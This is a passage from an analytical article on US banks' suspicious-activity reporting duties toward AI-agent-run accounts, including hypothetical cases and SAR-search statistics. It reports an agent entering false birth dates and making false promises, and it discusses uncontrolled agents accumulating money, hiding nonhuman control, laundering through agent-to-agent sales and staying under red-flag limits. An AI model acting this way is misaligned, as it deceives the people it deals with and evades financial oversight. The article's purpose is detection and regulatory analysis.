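In 2025, payment companies began introducing ways to identify AI agents, mainly to help shops accept purchases from agents without letting in fraudulent software.

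With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent adds a digital signature to its requests to a shop's website, and the shop can check that Visa recognizes the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute for the card number, so that the agent's purchases can be distinguished from the cardholder's own. Google's Agent Payments Protocol includes a signed record for the card network and the bank that issued the card. They can tell from this record that an agent took part and whether the customer was present when the agent paid.

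The labels could help a card issuer understand unusual spending. If a customer who normally makes five purchases a month makes 90 in one month, the issuer might see that an agent made 85 of them. It could then ask her whether she authorized the agent, instead of assuming someone had stolen her card.

These labels are less useful for money coming in. When a buyer's agent pays a shop by card, the label may reach the shop, the card network and the buyer's card issuer, but the shop's own bank normally receives only a payout. The label also describes the buyer's agent, not any agent that runs the shop. Ordinary bank transfers carry codes for the type of payment, but no established code means that an AI agent sent it. The consulting company's bank is therefore unlikely to learn about the agent from incoming payments.

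Some agents pay for online services with stablecoins through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. The agent requests something from a website, receives a price and sends the payment with its next request. This suits very small payments, such as a few cents for a piece of data. The payment appears on a public ledger, but the entry doesn't necessarily show that an AI agent made it.

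Gorelov thinks banks need more than labels and proposes a "know your agent" process, in which a bank would verify who owns an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether anyone can trace its decisions. He suggests that the BSA might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. That link is easy to make when the agent works through the customer's own account. The rest of his proposal goes beyond banks' current duties, because the identification rules apply to the customer and not to her software.

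Even if every payment made by an AI agent were correctly labeled, the bank would still have to judge the payment's purpose under the clause. A bank could know that an agent sent $8,000 to a supplier and still not know what the company bought.

### Which features look suspicious

Several features of an AI-run account resemble red flags that regulators have published or that banks commonly use. Most of these features are also common in businesses that have run on ordinary software for years.

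| What the bank sees | Red flag it resembles | Ordinary business with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at all hours | Constant activity that doesn't fit a one-person business | A subscription service that bills automatically |
| Many small receipts from unconnected people | An account that collects money from scam victims | A phone app or online shop |
| Money that leaves soon after it arrives | An account used as a temporary resting place | An online marketplace that pays its sellers |
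| Many refunds or reversed payments | A new account with frequent payment reversals | A clothing shop with free returns |
| Logins from an unfamiliar computer | A device or location that doesn't fit the customer's documents | A company whose accounting software connects to the bank |

Gorelov warns that continuous transfers by agents can confuse monitoring systems, because banks built those systems to spot departures from human habits. His concern is reasonable for consumer accounts, where few people move money every day. But companies have used software for decades to run payroll, collect subscriptions and move spare cash into savings, so a bank can learn very little about a business from payments at 3 a.m.

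A bank learns more from small receipts if it compares them with what the customer sells. Payments of $80 each from 800 people would be normal for a language-learning app, but a software consultancy usually has fewer clients, most of them companies. The bank would have more reason to ask the consultancy about those payments, whether or not an AI agent ran the business.

The destination of rapid transfers matters. An agent that moves spare cash into its owner's savings account every evening is doing what many banks offer as a standard service. Transfers to a changing list of strangers are harder to understand, and the agent's speed doesn't explain why those people received money.

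Some warning signs may come from an agent's mistakes. Faisal reports that in the test of 15 businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. If an agent gave a bank false information about its owner, the bank would see one of the clearest red flags on FinCEN's 1996 list, even if the owner didn't know. Broken promises to customers could lead to refunds and disputed payments that look like fraud.

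Automation doesn't explain very well why the consulting company's account shows almost no spending. An agent that did $896,000 of work would probably run up noticeable charges for the AI model, and it would have needed a way to find clients. All 12 sales in the Andon Labs test came through paid Google advertisements. The bank could reasonably ask who pays for the model and how clients heard of the company. The owner may have good answers, such as a personal credit card and a large online following, and the bank could check both.

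## Whether unexplained accumulation by an AI meets the clause

The consulting company's bank would probably have to report the incoming payments if nobody could explain them, but it wouldn't have to if the owner could show what her clients had paid for. The AI agent doesn't change either result, although it can make an explanation harder to get.

Very few people have written about this question, and no court or regulator appears to have applied the clause to an AI-run account. The nearest legal writing deals with companies that AI systems control. In AI safety, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) focuses on harms from cryptocurrency, though it also lists products that let agents pay from ordinary bank accounts. More generally, US law has no special exception for agents, so the existing BSA rules apply, as the accounting firm KPMG explains in *Your money,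 their agent*.

### Four versions of the company

Suppose the $896,000 arrived in 1,120 payments averaging $800, or about $179,000 a month. After an alert, an analyst at the bank asks the owner about the money. The table gives the likely result in four versions of this case. Under the proxy reading of the statute, the bank must report only if the facts point to a possible violation of law, while under the no-explanation reading, a missing explanation is enough to require a report.

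| Version | Purpose limb | Customer limb | Known reasonable explanation | Proxy reading | No-explanation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The owner told the bank about the agent and has invoices | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, if the bank had good reason to expect sales of this size | Yes | No report | No report |
| (b) She didn't mention the agent, but explains it when asked and has records | Doesn't apply | Applies | Yes | No report | No report |
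| (c) She can't say where the money comes from or what it is for | Probably applies | Applies | None | Probably must report | Must report |
| (d) No human answers | Probably applies | Applies | None, unless the bank finds one elsewhere | Probably must report | Must report |

Most of the payments are far below the $5,000 threshold, so the bank has to add them together to reach it. The owner could argue that the payments are unrelated because they came from hundreds of clients who have never met. That argument is fair if the clients are real, but then she can explain the money and doesn't need the argument. If nobody can explain the money, the pattern of payments into one account is a good reason to treat them as related. The account receives about $6,000 on an average day, so a single day's payments would be enough to meet the threshold.

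### When the owner has an explanation

In version (a), the owner can produce an invoice for every payment. The analyst can't sensibly check all 1,120, so he might pick 30 at random. If 10% of the invoices were fake, the chance that his sample would contain no fakes is about 4%:

> 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

He would still have to recognize fake invoices, which is difficult because an AI agent can write a thousand tidy ones in minutes. Invoices that match the payments show only that the company's paperwork agrees with its bank statement. Evidence from outside the company is better, such as a client who confirms by phone that the agent repaired its booking system. If such evidence supports the sample, the bank has a reasonable explanation and needn't file a report.

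In version (b), the owner never mentioned the agent. Small businesses rarely tell their banks which software they use, so the omission isn't suspicious by itself, though it would be suspicious if she had claimed to employ six programmers. The receipts aren't what the bank would expect from a one-person consultancy, so the customer limb applies and the bank needs her explanation. If her evidence is as good as in version (a), the bank has no duty to report. It should then correct its records, which UBS failed to do for the professor who had moved to Russia.

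If she answers only that "my AI does it" and sends no records, the bank is much closer to version (c).

### When nobody has an explanation

Suppose that in version (c) the owner told the agent to make money and never checked how. The clause depends on what the bank knows, so her ignorance doesn't settle whether it is met. If the payment descriptions mention website repairs and several payers confirm that they ordered them, the bank has an explanation that the owner lacks. The analyst can look for an explanation outside the company, since FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed in September 2026 that SAR secrecy doesn't stop banks from discussing the facts of a transaction with other banks and third parties.

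If the bank finds no explanation, it must report under the no-explanation reading. It probably must under the proxy reading too, because a new account that collects money from hundreds of strangers for an owner who can't say why resembles a money mule's account. The agent might be selling something illegal, or a fraudster might have supplied it to use the owner's account, but the bank doesn't have to determine which. The bank may also warn the owner about money-mule schemes.

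In version (d), nobody replies to the bank's emails, calls or letters. The owner might be ill, dead or careless, or might never have existed. The bank still has no explanation, and it should check again who owns the account. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order on Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*, a bank must verify a company's owners again if it learns facts that reasonably cast doubt on its earlier information. A disconnected phone number and a returned letter might be enough. If the owner's identity turns out to be false, the proxy reading is easy to satisfy, because lying to a bank to open an account can itself be a crime.

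The agent may answer the bank when the owner doesn't. The clause doesn't require an explanation to come from a person, so the bank could accept the agent's explanation of the sales if clients confirmed it. The bank would then have no duty to report the payments under the clause, but it still couldn't reach its customer. The due diligence rule also normally requires a bank to identify a person with significant responsibility for managing the company, and the agent can't be that person.

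### Whether earning money is enough of a purpose

A company exists to earn money, so a client's payment for work has a business purpose even if an AI agent found the client, set the price and did the work. The clause refers to the transaction's purpose and doesn't require that a human chose it.

This argument can be too broad, because if getting richer were a business purpose, every deposit would have one, including the proceeds of a scam. The purpose has to come from what the payer received in exchange, such as the consulting that a real consultancy provides. FFIEC's manual for bank examiners lists receipts with no apparent links to legitimate contracts, goods or services as a red flag, and that describes version (c) well.

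Another objection is that an AI system has no purposes in the legal sense, so a sale that no person wanted has no purpose either. Andres Knobel's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to design the most appealing shoe and decides to sell the shoes to test their appeal. Nobody asked for a shoe business, but someone who pays $90 for a pair has an obvious reason to buy them, and the bank would see an ordinary sale. The objection therefore fails whenever the buyer is a person who wanted what he bought.

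The case for applying the clause is stronger when AI agents are on both sides of a transaction. Suppose 40 other companies' agents buy market reports from the consulting company's agent, and no person reads the reports. The bank knows who owns all the companies and where their money came from, but none of the owners can explain why their agents bought the reports. KPMG's red flags include circular payments and agent-to-agent transfers with no clear business purpose.

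Unlike in the four versions in the table, the two readings of the statute could lead to different results in this case. The bank would have to report the sales under the no-explanation reading, but not under the proxy reading if it could rule out a violation. In practice it rarely could, because, as *Agentic Commerce* (Faquir and Werle, 2025) points out, a sale between agents can look legitimate while its real function is to launder money or evade sanctions.

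### Whether a new profile removes the trigger

The part of the clause about the customer depends on what the bank would normally expect from that particular customer. If the owner tells the bank at the start that her agent already has several hundred clients waiting and may bring in $200,000 a month, receipts of $179,000 aren't unusual for her company.

Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken (2026), in *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI*, support recording this sort of information. They suggest that firms ask what an AI tool is allowed to do, who sets its limits, whether a person can override it and whether it leaves an audit trail. They don't regard the tool itself as the customer, but the answers could affect the customer's risk profile. Their advice is mainly for firms that deal with cryptocurrency wallets, but the questions would suit the consulting company's bank just as well.

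A customer's prediction can't settle what a bank should *normally* expect. A launderer could tell his bank to expect large payments from strangers, and the payments would then match his profile. But if a company with no clients, product or history forecasts receipts of $200,000 a month, the bank should question the forecast on the day the account opens. The purpose limb also still applies, so the bank can't excuse receipts that have no link to any sale merely because the customer predicted them.

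Telling the bank about the agent isn't enough either. An agent might earn $500 a month or $500,000, so a bank that knows only that the customer "uses AI" doesn't know what activity to expect. If it wrote "AI-run, activity unpredictable" in the profile, it would have no basis for calling any payment out of character and so couldn't rely on the customer limb.

If the company kept its money at a cryptocurrency exchange that counts as a money services business, the exchange would not have to consider whether the transactions were normal for that customer. In version (b), it would have to consider only whether the payments had a purpose, so the owner's failure to mention the agent would matter even less.

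### What "an AI earned it" explains

If a company says only that "an AI earned it," the bank learns how the company did the work, but not who the clients were or what they bought. That doesn't fully explain where the money came from, just as a restaurant owner wouldn't explain $896,000 in takings by telling the bank about her new oven.

Once the bank has evidence of the sales, it usually knows the source and purpose of each receipt. If a client paid $800 for a repaired website, the money came from the client and settled a bill. The clause concerns the purpose of each transaction, so the bank doesn't need to know what the company wants the money for, or even whether it has a plan for it.

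Outgoing payments need their own explanation, as in the 2018 UBS case, but many of an AI-run company's payments would have an obvious purpose. Suppose the agent spends $300,000 on computing power. The bank sees a software company paying a cloud provider, which is very ordinary. The clause almost certainly wouldn't cover this payment, even though someone worried about AI systems gathering resources might find it more alarming than anything else in the account.

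### Receipts and the growing balance

The bank can't report a balance under the clause, even if an analyst who has accepted the explanation for the receipts still finds it odd that the balance only grows. In versions (a) and (b), each receipt has an explanation.

The best counterargument is that missing payments can be revealing. A profitable business normally pays its suppliers, its owner and its taxes. If the consulting company has paid none of them after five months, the bank might suspect tax evasion, or wonder whether the owner really controls the account.

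Those doubts are a good reason to look at the receipts again, and the bank would have to report the receipts if it no longer found the explanation for them reasonable. But the customer limb covers only transactions that someone makes or attempts, so the absence of a tax payment doesn't count as an out-of-character transaction. The owner may pay the tax from another account, or not owe it yet.

When the accumulated money leaves the account, the bank can also consider where it goes and how it is sent. A single transfer of $850,000 to the owner's savings account needs little explanation, but 60 transfers totaling the same amount to people the bank has never heard of need a great deal.

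### Whether autonomy matters at all

So far, the bank's duty has depended on whether it can explain the payments, not on how much the agent does without a person. If a hired manager ran the consulting company instead of an AI agent, the results in versions (a) and (b) would be the same. In version (c), the bank would have to report unexplained receipts whether the owner had left everything to a manager or to an agent.

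The difference is that the bank could ask the manager, who would probably remember some of the clients and could get into trouble for lying. An agent can also answer questions, but its answers need more checking, and the bank may not know how to reach it or even that it exists. The law firm Cahill (2026) similarly argues, about sanctions, that nobody has the usual opportunity to vet the other party when no person takes part in a payment. Autonomy therefore makes missing explanations more likely, which should lead to more reports even though the clause doesn't mention autonomy.

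LoPucki's law review article *Algorithmic Entities* argues that an algorithm can lawfully have exclusive control of an American limited liability company, and that governments can't tell which companies have nonhuman controllers. LoPucki warns that such companies could hide that an algorithm controls them while they accumulate wealth. If LoPucki is right, version (d) could describe a company that has broken no law, and its bank would still have to report the payments if the bank couldn't explain them.

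Knobel proposes addressing the problem earlier, by requiring every company to have at least one human and checking that this person exists when the company is formed or changes hands. This would make it harder for an AI system to set up a company behind an invented owner. It would help less when a real owner passes the check and then ignores the bank's letters.

In an article for the Tax Justice Network, he compares AI-registered companies to a pair of companies that own each other. No person appears in the chain of ownership, but somebody probably still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. An analyst in version (d) could similarly look for whoever pays for the agent or can switch it off.

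*SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on AI agents in commerce, raises the more basic question of who the customer is when an agent controls an account. It could be the person who deployed the agent, the company that supplied the model or the developer of the surrounding software. For an ordinary US bank account, the customer is whoever holds it. *SoK* proposes a similar approach for platforms that host agents' wallets, in which the person who deploys the agent would prove her identity and the agent wouldn't count as a regulated entity.

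### Reporting when there is no duty

In versions (a) and (b), the bank might still be uneasy about an agent that has saved $900,000. The rule in the eCFR lets it file a report voluntarily, but only if it believes that a suspicious transaction is relevant to a possible violation of law. Unease about AI doesn't meet that test, and neither does the size of the balance, because it isn't illegal for an AI agent to do its job well.

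A bank could reply that almost any account might involve some violation. *SoK* suggests, for instance, that agents making many transactions could be unregistered money services businesses. But a company that sells its own services doesn't become a money transmitter just because it receives many payments. The bank would have better grounds if the agent accepted money from some people and passed it on to others for a fee.

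The limit also affects the bank's legal protection. The rule shields a bank from liability to its customer when it voluntarily discloses "any possible violation of law or regulation." If a bank reported the company only because it found AI-run businesses worrying, and the company learned of the report, the company could argue that it disclosed no possible violation. Courts might well protect the bank anyway, but the bank would be taking a risk for a report of doubtful value.

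Voluntary reports are more useful for early signs that involve small sums. If the company's first $3,000 came from people who all complained that they had received nothing, the bank could report the payments before they totaled $5,000.

### How well a report would work as a warning

A SAR might contain the facts needed to identify an AI agent that is quietly building up money and that no person controls, but somebody would have to find the report.

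This example shows how hard that would be. Apart from the total number of reports, all the figures are assumptions:

- Financial institutions file 4.105 million new SARs a year, the total for 2025 that Forvis Mazars gives.
- In a year, 50 agents that no person controls build up money in US accounts.
- Institutions file one report on each of 20 of these agents. The other 30 have invoices and other records good enough to satisfy the bank.
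- An investigator needs ten minutes to read a report.

An investigator who picked a report at random would have about a 1 in 205,000 chance of finding one of the 20. Reading all the reports would take 684,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 300 people.

In practice, investigators search SARs. The IRS (2026) reports that its criminal investigators ran more than 2.2 million such searches in fiscal 2025. But a search for a suspect's name finds the consulting company only if somebody already suspects it, and a useful warning has to reach people who don't yet suspect it.

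They could search by subject instead. The table includes further assumptions about how many reports each search would return and how many of the 20 agents those reports would cover. The figure of 396,000 reports with the no-purpose box ticked is based on the assumption that banks tick an average of two boxes per report.

| Reports the investigator reads | Number of reports | Uncontrolled agents among them | Chance that a report concerns one | Reading time |
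|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new SARs | 4,105,000 | 20 | 1 in 205,000 | 684,000 hours |
| Bank reports with the no-purpose box ticked | 396,000 | 16 | 1 in 25,000 | 66,000 hours |
| Reports that mention AI | 60,000 | 8 | 1 in 7,500 | 10,000 hours |
| Reports with a key term for AI-run accounts | 5,000 | 12 | 1 in 417 | 833 hours |
| Reports with the key term and at least $100,000 unexplained | 500 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 83 hours |

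A search for "AI" does badly because most results would concern deepfakes and scams, and it would miss every report from a bank that didn't know it was dealing with an agent. The table is based on the assumption that a search for the key term would find more agents, because FinCEN would publish the term with a list of red flags, and some banks would then ask customers whether an agent was running the account.

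### What a key term would change

A report with the key term would be nearly 500 times as likely to concern an uncontrolled agent as a report picked at random. Two people could read all 5,000 reports with the term in under three months. Adding a minimum amount would also help, although 49 out of 50 reports would still be false leads.

The assumed 5,000 is a plausible size for a collection of reports on one subject. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that FinCEN counted 29,266 reports of suspected human smuggling in 2024 and 11,018 in 2025. The amount is worth including in a search because, in the same data, banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports over the three years FinCEN studied, but these covered about 61% of the money.

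The result depends heavily on how banks used the term. If they added it to reports on any customer with automated payments, it might appear on 100,000 reports and cover 15 of the agents. The chance would fall to about 1 in 6,700, and reading the reports would take nearly 17,000 hours. If banks forgot to include the term, the investigator wouldn't see their reports. Seiright, a vendor's blog, describes this problem with reports on the financial exploitation of older people.

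FinCEN could reduce both problems by defining the term narrowly, perhaps to cover only accounts where an AI system appears to start most of the payments and no person has been able to explain them. That would exclude versions (a) and (b), and the bank would be reporting (c) and (d) anyway, so the term would add very little work.

FinCEN's labels for marijuana businesses are a precedent for sorting reports this way. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), banks file a first report within 30 days of taking on such a business and another every 90 days. FinCEN has used the reports to publish figures on how many banks serve the industry. A similar census of AI-run accounts would be interesting, but FinCEN couldn't order one on the same basis, because software consulting isn't a federal crime.

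A count of key-term reports wouldn't measure how many agents were out of control, either. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) reports FinCEN's caution that the filings behind its total for certain cross-border payments can include lawful activity and don't verify any crime. A rise from 5,000 reports to 10,000 might mean only that twice as many people were using agents to run their businesses.

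No search could find the 30 agents that banks never reported. Faquir and Werle warn that the usual red flags may not work when agents keep their transactions within limits that resemble normal consumer behavior. An agent with real clients wouldn't need to imitate consumers. If it earned its money honestly, kept excellent records and answered the bank's emails promptly, the bank would have no reason to file a suspicious-activity report.
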